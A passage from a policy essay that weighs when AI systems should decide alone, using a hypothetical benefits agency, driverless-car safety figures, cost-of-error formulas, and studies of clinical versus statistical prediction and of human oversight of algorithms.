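| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars released early save few lives at first. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer would prevent about 185 deaths a year if they did 5% of the driving, compared with more than 26,000 if they were 90% safer and did 80% of it. Early release saves so many lives in the model mainly because it helps reach the second situation sooner. The cars improve with the extra miles, and buyers have longer to get used to them.

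The result therefore depends on whether the cars need widespread use to become safe. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that the two policies could lead to similar numbers of deaths if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, but they consider this implausible.

Kalra also doesn't recommend releasing the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thinks the right point is probably somewhere between the two policies, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and states that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

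### How safe driverless cars are now

Since then, at least one company's cars have become very safe without being widely used. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times as many.

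Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who is at fault. The last two columns are approximations calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |

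With only three serious crashes, luck could have affected the result, but the true reduction is probably at least 85% if the human benchmark is right. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026), covering 220 million miles, found almost the same reductions and 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury.

Waymo publishes the comparison itself, and it covers one company in five areas without long, snowy winters. The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Kalra and Groves modelled how many deaths the cars would prevent, which the figures can't yet show because, at the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

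These results weaken the argument for releasing cars that are barely better than people, because Waymo's cars improved so much while doing a tiny share of the country's driving. But they are a strong argument against delaying cars that are already this safe. If a city with similar roads and weather keeps them out until they are perfect, more people there will probably be seriously injured.

### Saving the rules for the most consequential uses

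A government can follow this view and still have rules by concentrating them on a few uses. The White House Office of Management and Budget did this in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. It told federal agencies to adopt AI faster and reserved its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

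An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding, in writing, that complying would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt.

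If the benefits agency were federal, its system would almost certainly count as high-impact. Waivers make sense when a safeguard would do more harm than good, for example when a lengthy test would delay an emergency warning system. But the person who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants the system, which is the kind of conflict NIST's guidance warns against.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) to help regulators choose which uses of AI deserve attention. Singapore also wants to leave space for innovation, but the framework goes further by scoring an AI system's benefits alongside its harms. A regulator first does a quick check and drops any use with no significant foreseeable harm or benefit. The regulator then scores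 the remaining uses in ten categories of harm and ten matching categories of benefit, for example from 1 to 5.

| | How large is it? | How likely is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How acute it is, how widely it spreads, whether it falls unequally on some groups, how long it lasts | Its probability, how often it happens, how hard it is to detect in time, whether people can opt out |
| Benefit | How acute it is, how widely it spreads, whether groups share it proportionally, how long it lasts | Its probability, how often it happens |

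The benefits agency's system would probably get high scores for harm even though only 3% of its reviews go wrong, because its mistakes affect people with little money, claimants can't opt out, and some pay without realising they owe nothing. But unlike Canada's questionnaire, the framework also lets the regulator count 1,000 fewer wrong demands a year as a benefit.

A high score means only that the regulator should look more closely, after which it might ban the system, require safeguards or encourage its use. SCSP suggests several ways to decide what counts as highly consequential, such as whether one category of harm passes a threshold or whether total harm exceeds total benefit. The second method is doubtful because SCSP warns that a score of 4 doesn't mean exactly twice as much as a 2. Adding up the scores could let several small conveniences outweigh one person losing their home.

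Some of the scores also measure the developer's effort instead of the harm. According to SCSP's appendix, a system should get a 5 for lost opportunities if nobody has addressed bias, and a 1 if the developers have adequately addressed it. The regulator learns little from that score about how much a person loses when the system wrongly refuses them a job or a benefit.

### Do advance rules reduce innovation?

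ITIF claims that the GDPR reduced investment in European technology startups and cut the market share of small online advertising firms by 30%. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that requiring government approval before a company releases an AI model may similarly protect the large developers it is meant to restrain, because they can absorb the cost much more easily than startups can.

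More detailed evidence comes from the market for phone apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model to compare the market with and without the law, they estimate that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

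The fall in new apps matters more than the exits, because many of the apps that exited may have had few users. Developers often can't predict which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts probably prevents some successes. This is good evidence that rules can prevent useful products and that nobody then notices the loss.

The GDPR estimate is weaker evidence against suitability tests. The GDPR applied to the whole European market at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes in those years. The estimate also leaves out any gains in privacy. The GDPR imposes continuing duties on almost everyone who handles personal data, whereas a suitability test might take a team two weeks. A test that applied only to systems like the benefits agency's would affect far fewer products.

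*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz and Laukyte, 2025) rejects the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. It argues that rules such as the EU AI Act can help companies by giving them legal certainty and consumers' trust. That is plausible when, for example, a hospital won't buy software until it knows who is liable for mistakes. But it is a position paper and doesn't measure these gains or compare them with the costs.

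### When correction comes too late

The main difficulty with correcting problems later is called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it may be too widespread to change without great expense.

Cars are a favourable case for this view because a crash is hard to miss. Police record it, insurers investigate it, and the company can change the software before the next trip. A government agency's wrong demand for money is harder to notice because it looks just like a correct one, and the recipient may assume the agency is right. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, sent unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people before the government ended it.

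The benefits agency also doesn't face some of the pressures that ITIF expects to control bad products. A claimant can't switch to another agency the way a customer can leave a shop whose chatbot they dislike, and suing may cost more than the debt.

### What would settle the argument over delay?

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that moderate versions of the two principles are compatible. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a good innovation or allowing a bad one. It should allow the innovation if the expected loss from wrongly blocking it is much higher, and block it if the expected loss from wrongly allowing it is much higher. When the two losses are closer, it should wait and monitor. The principles conflict only when their supporters refuse to weigh one kind of loss against the other. Kaivanto puts ITIF in this group, which seems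 a little harsh because ITIF accepts case-by-case regulation.

A simplified version of this reasoning shows what the benefits agency needs to find out. Suppose the AI will make wrong demands in either 3% of reviews, as forecast, or 10%. The agency can let the AI work alone now, or spend a year finding out which figure is right while its officers continue as before.

If the forecast is right, waiting costs $4.4 million, made up of $2.9 million in lost savings and $1.5 million in harm from the officers' extra mistakes. If the true rate is 10%, letting the AI work alone costs $6.1 million a year more than using officers, until someone notices and stops it. The last column shows how likely the 3% forecast has to be for an immediate launch to have the lower expected cost.

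| Time needed to notice and stop a bad system | Loss if the true rate is 10% | Launch now if the forecast is at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.5 million | 26% |
| 1 year | $6.1 million | 58% |
| 3 years | $18.3 million | 81% |

An agency that can catch a failure in three months can reasonably launch a system that it thinks will probably fail, but if catching the failure would take three years, it should be fairly sure of its forecast before launching. Two people can therefore agree about how risky the AI is and still disagree about whether to delay the launch, because one expects the agency to catch a failure sooner.

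For past failures of government systems, researchers could record how long each lasted before anyone noticed, how long the agency then took to stop it, and how much of the harm the agency repaired. Systems that tests prevented are harder to study because they were never built, but a government could publish a list of the projects it rejected and follow similar ones that other governments built. For driverless cars, researchers could compare total road injuries in cities that allowed them early with injuries in similar cities that allowed them later.

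A *regulatory sandbox* is an option between launching fully and waiting. A regulator lets a company try out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while watching it closely. Kaivanto values sandboxes because they limit the harm from a mistake while the regulator learns how large that harm would be. If the benefits agency tried the AI on 5,000 live cases and the true error rate was 10%, about 500 people would get wrong demands, compared with 200 if officers had handled the cases. The 300 extra wrong demands would do real harm, but a full launch would cause 6,000 extra in a year.

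### The verdict on the benefits agency

Given the agency's forecast, people who hold this view would choose full autonomy because the AI would make fewer mistakes than the officers, and having an officer check every result would add $1.2 million a year in costs. They wouldn't require either the AI or the officers to be perfect.

They should be careful about counting only total costs, though. Because the AI is so cheap to run, it could make wrong demands in 5.9% of reviews and still match the officers on running costs and harm combined. The agency would keep the savings while about 1,900 more people a year received wrong demands. If AI and people have to meet the same standard, as ITIF proposes, the AI should make wrong demands in no more than 4% of reviews, which is the officers' rate.

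The agency would also have to pay for the correction that this view relies on. It could have experts re-examine 500 randomly chosen reviews a month, at $30 each, for $180,000 a year. At a 3% error rate they would expect to find about 15 wrong demands in each month's sample, and at 10% about 50, so they would probably notice a serious fault within the first month. The agency could also wait 60 days before collecting money, which would give the experts time to find the fault and withdraw the demands before anyone paid.

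## View five: let measured performance decide

People who hold the fifth view want an organisation to measure how well people, the AI and the two together do a job, with no presumption for or against AI. The organisation would then give each decision to whichever option minimises the cost of the work plus the harm from mistakes. The benefits agency's officers would be judged in the same way as the AI, and they could lose the job or regain it as the figures change.

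### Formulas against experts

The idea comes from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. An expert can weigh the facts and make a judgement, or someone can put them into a formula or table. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

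The earliest study they know of, from 1928, looked at 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. A sociologist counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each offender's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

Grove later gathered 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting health and human behaviour. He and Meehl counted one as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and their experience made little or no difference. The full analysis, *Clinical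 versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced person will do better. It is weaker evidence for AI, because many of the formulas were simple sums that a clerk could work out, and nearly half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in a tie because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

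Grove and Meehl also reject the reply that experts can use both methods. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. But people can still make the ratings that a formula combines. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatrists rated patients on 30 points, and a formula's predictions from those ratings were right more often than the psychiatrists' own.

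Another way to share the work is to give each side the cases it handles best. The 136 studies provide little evidence on this, because Grove and Meehl left out some comparisons in which experts could skip difficult cases and the formula couldn't.

### Working out the cheapest arrangement

In the benefits example, let *H* be the average harm from a wrong demand and *p* the share of the AI's reviews that lead to one. An officer's review costs $30 and goes wrong 4% of the time, so its expected total cost is 30 + 0.04*H*. The AI's review costs 1 + *pH*. The AI is therefore the better choice when

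*p* < 0.04 + 29/*H*

The 4% is the officers' error rate. The other term is the extra error rate that the $29 saving per review can offset, and it shrinks as the harm grows. If a wrong demand does $1,500 of harm, the AI can be wrong up to 5.9% of the time. At $15,000, the limit is 4.2%, so the AI has to be nearly as accurate as the officers, no matter how cheap it is.

At the forecast error rate of 3% and $1,500 of harm per mistake, a review costs $90 in total with an officer and $46 with the AI alone. If an officer checks the AI's work, catches a share *c* of its mistakes and adds none, the total in dollars is 13 + 45(1 − *c*). This is lower than $46 only if the officer catches more than 27% of the mistakes.

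| Harm per wrong demand | Officer alone | AI alone | AI with an officer who catches half | AI beats officers if its error rate is below | Checking pays if officers catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $46 | $13 | $19 | 11.3% | 100% |
| $1,500 | $90 | $46 | $36 | 5.9% | 27% |
| $15,000 | $630 | $451 | $238 | 4.2% | 2.7% |

This view doesn't always favour full autonomy. When mistakes are very harmful, even a fairly careless checker is worth having. People who match autonomy to harm would also recommend a checker, but they would do so because of the stakes, whereas under this view the checker has to catch enough mistakes to justify its use.

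Officers who check the AI can also make things worse by overruling it when it is right. If this causes a wrong demand in 1% of reviews, the cost rises by $15 per review, and officers have to catch 60% of the AI's mistakes to make up for it. The choice between the last two arrangements therefore depends heavily on the experiments on human reviewers discussed in the next section.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

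The agency can check only some of the reviews. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out how a machine should choose which cases to pass to a person. The machine decides a case itself unless the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of passing the case on.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applies the rule to an IT help desk that has to send each request to the right team. A correct assignment costs nothing, having a person sort the request costs 1, and a wrong assignment costs 5. If the software has an estimated 80% chance of being right, the expected cost of letting it decide is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as using a person. The software should therefore decide when the estimate is above 80% and pass the request to a person when it is below. The estimate doesn't have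 to be exact, since 88% and 96% lead to the same action.

Gupta tested this on 9,567 real requests with a simple statistical classifier. When the classifier routed everything, it sent 15.3% of requests to the wrong team. When people sorted the doubtful ones, 3.5% went to the wrong team and the total cost fell by 38%. The figures imply that people had to sort roughly a third of the requests. The costs are assumed, but Gupta also tried 16 combinations of costs, and in 14 of them passing some requests to people cost less than passing on all or none of them.

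The benefits agency could do something similar. Suppose the AI can pick out 20,000 doubtful reviews, 13% of which would lead to a wrong demand, compared with 0.5% of the other 80,000. The overall rate is still 3%. Suppose also that officers catch half of the mistakes in the files they check and add none.

| Arrangement | Running cost | Wrong demands | Total cost including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
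| AI alone | $0.10 million | 3,000 | $4.60 million |
| Officers check every review | $1.30 million | 1,500 | $3.55 million |
| Officers check only the doubtful reviews | $0.34 million | 1,700 | $2.89 million |

Checking the 80,000 easy reviews as well would cost $960,000 and prevent 200 wrong demands, or $4,800 for each one. That is too much if a wrong demand does $1,500 of harm, but the agency should check everything if it thinks the harm is above $4,800.

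All of this requires the AI's confidence to match its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right in about 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these probabilities contain errors. In Gupta's test, the best cut-off for the classifier was 60% instead of 80%, which suggests that the classifier was right more often than its scores implied.

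The language models that Gupta tested had the opposite problem. Given a few examples, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every request and got 46% right. After Gupta corrected the confidence scores, seven of the eight language-model setups passed every request to a person. The models were small or old, and the prompts didn't define the categories, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models. But the agency would have to run the same check on whichever model it chose.

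A system may also be confident about a case that is unlike its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes these unfamiliar cases from ambiguous ones. If the government introduced a new benefit, for example, the AI might apply the old rules to it with complete confidence. The agency should send such cases to officers however confident the AI is.

### How much a second opinion adds

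Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other statements to people, which was more accurate than using the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimates for those statements added almost nothing.

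The original experiment used GPT-4o. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculate the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The new policy still gives people some of the statements, but it is barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Full automation could easily be the better choice once the cost of people's time is included.

The price of that time made a large difference to the policy in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which chooses between an AI, a radiologist and a radiologist with AI help for each chest X-ray. When the radiologist's time was free, the policy used a radiologist for 94% of the X-rays in checks for one condition and 78% for another. As the price rose, it used radiologists less and eventually gave every X-ray to the AI. Each condition had only 65 test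 X-rays, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

A person's opinion is also worth less if it draws on the same evidence as the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who counts some evidence twice because they treat the AI's advice as independent when it partly repeats what they already know. As the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone if the overlap is large, but if it is small, there is a stage in between when the two do best together. In the model, the AI alone eventually does best in every case unless people get better at using it.

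This result is theoretical, but the benefits agency can use it to ask whether its checks add information that the AI lacked. An officer who rereads the payslips that the AI has already read may add little, while one who phones the claimant might learn that the employer recorded the wrong dates.

### Autonomy as a success rate

An agent may do many tasks of different lengths, so a single error rate doesn't describe it well. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define an agent's autonomy as the hardest level of task it completes above a chosen success rate, with difficulty measured by the number of distinct steps in the task.

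Suppose an agent completes 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 60% of four-step tasks. Its autonomy is 3 if the user requires 80% success, but only 1 if the user requires 90%. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues recommend breaking tasks that are too hard for the agent into simpler ones.

The definition is useful because the user has to choose a success rate. The example uses 80%, which would be far too low for the benefits agency. At that rate, if every failure led to a wrong demand, a review would cost $301 in total, compared with $90 for an officer. The cost rule gives a better threshold of about 94%.

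Breaking up a task doesn't necessarily help either. An agent that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time will get all five right only 77% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. The agency would need checks between the steps.

This definition also measures something closer to capability than to permission, two things the ExxonMobil procedure keeps separate. An agent could complete very long tasks reliably and still do terrible damage in its rare failures. There may also be no performance figures for the job in question. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined 43 sets of test tasks for agents and found that they concentrated heavily on programming. Legal work made up 0.3% of the examples and management 1.4%.

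### Mistakes that are easy to find and undo

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), sets out what to consider when a person or an AI agent hands over a task. The task's reversibility and its *verifiability* (how easily and cheaply someone can check the result) both affect how much freedom the recipient should get. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is highly verifiable, while open-ended research isn't.

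They use these properties at several stages:

- Before handing over a task, the delegator splits it until someone can verify each part.
- An agent may have standing permission for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, it gets permission only for the current task, and a person may have to approve it.
- If a reversible task fails, the system can automatically give it to another agent. If an irreversible, critical task fails, the system must stop or call a person.

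Both properties affect the agency's costs. A wrong demand does less harm if the agency can withdraw it before anyone pays, so the 60-day wait suggested earlier would lower *H*. Good verification methods make checks cheaper and more effective. The agency can therefore sometimes make the AI worth using without improving its accuracy.

Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to balance cost, quality, speed, privacy and uncertainty without combining them into one total, and to rule out any option that another beats on at least one of these and is no worse on the rest. This often leaves several options, so someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for a faster result. They also warn that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. The agency should therefore compare the AI and its officers on the same cases. If officers get all the difficult ones, their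 error rate will look worse even if they are better at the job.

### When one fault affects thousands of people

The average error rate also doesn't show clusters of mistakes, which worry people who hold the first view. Suppose the AI makes wrong demands in 2% of reviews in most years, but has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a serious fault that raises the rate to 52%. The long-run average is still 3%, and the expected cost is still $46 per review. But in a year with the fault, 52,000 people would get wrong demands.

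The harm to each person would probably be greater as well, because nobody could get through to the appeals office. If it doubled to $3,000 in the bad year, the AI's expected cost would rise to about $62, which is still below the officers' $90, so the rule would still favour the AI. The agency's main problem is that it can't learn the 1-in-50 figure from a trial, or even from several good years.

It can still limit the damage. The monthly sample checks proposed under the fourth view would reveal such a fault quickly, and if the agency stopped the system after one month, about 4,300 people would have received wrong demands instead of 52,000. Checking the first AI model with a different one might also help. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among agents makes them more likely to fail together, so a second copy of the same model would be a poor safeguard.

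### Harm that has no price

If the AI costs less than the officers, makes fewer mistakes and makes no worse ones, it is better whatever price the agency puts on losing a home. Critics of this view often object that nobody can set that price, but in this case the agency doesn't need to.

The price matters when the officers' mistakes and the AI's differ in severity. Suppose 1% of the officers' wrong demands lead to someone losing their home, but 5% of the AI's do, perhaps because an officer notices when a claimant is already behind on the rent. The officers would then cause 40 people to lose their homes each year and the AI 150. Choosing the AI would save $4.4 million a year in running costs and other harm, or $40,000 for each additional lost home. The agency would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and it should state its decision publicly rather than hide it in an average.

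It could also refuse to make the trade and look for the cheapest arrangement under which no more people lose their homes than now. Sending every case with rent arrears to an officer might achieve this. Neither method would satisfy someone who objects in principle to a machine making the decision, because that objection isn't about costs.

### Unequal error rates

The AI may also be much worse for some claimants than for others. Suppose 90,000 reviews concern people with one steady job and 10,000 concern people with casual work. The AI is wrong in 2% of the steady cases and 12% of the casual ones, while officers are wrong in 4% of each.

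| Arrangement | Wrong demands, steady work | Wrong demands, casual work | Total cost including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers do everything | 3,600 | 400 | $9.00 million |
| AI does everything | 1,800 | 1,200 | $4.60 million |
| AI does steady cases, officers do casual ones | 1,800 | 400 | $3.69 million |

The AI's overall rate is still 3%, but giving it every case would triple the number of wrong demands sent to casual workers. Measuring the groups separately leads to a fairer and cheaper arrangement.

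The cost rule can treat a group unfairly. If the AI were wrong in 5.5% of casual cases, it would still be under the 5.9% limit, and the agency would give it those cases under the cost rule. Casual workers would then get 550 wrong demands a year instead of 400 so that the agency could save money. To prevent this, the agency needs a separate condition that no group may get more wrong demands than it gets from officers. It also has to choose the groups carefully, because sorting cases by type of work is fairly easy to defend, but sorting them by ethnicity could be unlawful.

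An overall accuracy target can hide even larger differences. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) studied a method that gives a set of possible answers and aims to include the right one in, for example, 90% of cases. On data where one outcome was rare, such as card fraud, the method could meet its overall target while including the right answer in under 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome raised the figure for rare cases by about 62 percentage points on average across 15 datasets.

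### Measuring a system that doesn't exist yet

An unbuilt system has no performance to measure, but the agency can work out the 5.9% limit before anyone writes code. If nobody thinks the AI could meet that limit, the agency can decide not to build it.

If it seems possible, the next step is a trial on old files. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can test someone else's formula just by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That many cases are enough to detect a large difference, such as 50% versus 60%, but telling 3% from 4% would take the 5,000-file trial described earlier.

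The agency may not have to test every possible arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues measured how accurately people judged statements when they saw AI estimates of varying confidence, and used the results to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work. They then tested all five, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. That is impressive for fact-checking, but an error of that size would be too large for the agency, where the AI and the officers differ by only one point.

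If the trial confirms the forecast, the agency should let the AI do the reviews and have officers check the doubtful ones. If the AI can't identify the doubtful ones, officers should check every review, provided they catch more than 27% of the AI's mistakes and add none of their own. If they catch fewer, the AI should work alone. Having officers work alone would be the most expensive choice unless the AI turned out to be wrong about twice as often as forecast.

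The agency should also keep giving officers some randomly chosen files to review from scratch, without seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise it would soon be comparing the AI with an outdated error rate for officers, and the officers might no longer be able to do the job if the AI had to stop. Reviewing 2,000 files a year this way would cost $60,000.

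## Does human oversight make mixed control safe?

In the benefits example, paying an officer to check every AI review is worthwhile if the officer catches more than 27% of the AI's mistakes and adds none. The tests that match autonomy to harm depend most on real reviewers doing that well, because they deal with serious risk by adding a person. Canada's directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision at Level III. If the officer in the benefits example approves whatever the AI proposes, claimants are no safer than under full autonomy, and the agency spends $1.2 million a year on checks that prevent no mistakes.

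The second view has the same weak point. Arora and colleagues' ban on high-stakes actions allows their hospital agent only because a clinician signs each discharge. People who would build by default tend to see such checks as a burden, and they would be right to drop one that catches no errors.

### Forty-one policies with little evidence behind them

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff must be free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

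Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. US judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores favor release.

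None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that being able to override or understand the system improves decisions. Explanations, for example, can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Green also doubts that people can reliably weigh all the relevant information.

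The second flaw is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

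Oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After the false facial recognition match that led to Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had already admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Some of this evidence reflects more than people's ability to spot errors. A judge who detains someone against a tool's advice may understand the score but fear being blamed if that person is released and commits a crime. By contrast, an evaluation of Allegheny County's child welfare tool found that staff overrode many of its errors.

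Green would require two steps before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. First, the agency must justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Second, the public or a democratically accountable body must review and approve that justification, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. Green would have everyone assume the oversight is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise.

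The justification depends partly on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

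This table could lead to more autonomy than Canada's rules allow, even though Green is a critic of government algorithms. Adding up a claimant's wages takes little discretion, so the benefits AI could do most of the work if rigorous tests showed it to be accurate and fair. Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. An officer would still decide whether to waive a debt.

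### What happens when people and AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

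An agency should care most about the first result if it is legally required to keep people in charge, but about the second if it is free to choose, because the second suggests that a typical combination of person and AI does worse than the better of the two alone.

The averages combine two very different results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

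The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do better when people were creating something, such as text or images, but that could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference.

Both unfavourable conditions apply to the benefits agency, because a review is a decision and the AI is forecast to be better at it than the officers. If the combination's error rate were halfway between theirs, at 3.5%, a review would cost $65.50 in total, which is less than the officer's $90 but more than the AI's $46.

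### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether experts do better. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and compared their answers with those of five senior specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

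The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own opinion, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make the radiologists more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

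That conclusion applies to the 20,000 doubtful reviews that the agency could pass to its officers. In the earlier calculation, officers checked the AI's work on these files and caught half of the mistakes, which brought the total cost to $2.89 million a year. The agency could instead have officers review the files without seeing the AI's answer. At $30 each, these reviews would cost more to run, but if officers made wrong demands in 4% of the files, as they do in general, the total would fall to $2.48 million. Doubtful files are probably harder than average, so the agency would have to check whether the 4% rate holds for them. Reviewing them without the AI's answer is cheaper as long as the officers' error rate stays below about 5.4%.

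The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described under the fifth view, also tested ordinary human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person sees the AI's estimate and makes every final decision. The AI alone was right about 73.3% of the time. People who saw its estimates were right 73.5% of the time in the first round and 72.3% in the second, so having them make every decision did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

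A stronger model makes this worse. Agarwal and colleagues used people's responses from 2024 to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time, but they predict that accuracy would fall to 83% if a person made each final decision after seeing its estimate. They didn't run a new experiment, and people might defer more to a model they know is better. But the prediction fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add least when the AI is better than they are, which is true of more and more tasks.

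The last column of the table shows the mistakes people removed minus the mistakes they added, for comparison with the benefits agency's threshold. The first two rows come from a study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe.

| Task | AI alone is wrong | Person with AI advice is wrong | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 27% | 10% | 63% fewer |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 27% | 31% | 15% more |
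| Fact-checking with GPT-4o | 26.7% | 26.5% and 27.7% | Almost none |
| Fact-checking with GPT-5.6 Sol (predicted) | 13.6% | 17% | 25% more |

Only the bird experiment passes, and it is the only one in the table where people were better than the AI to begin with (81% right, compared with 73%). Four results are too few to give an average for all human oversight, but they do show that an agency shouldn't assume its officers will pass.

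These experiments also provide little evidence about having a human on the loop, where a person watches a system run and stops it when something goes wrong. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision instead.

### Why reviewers get it wrong

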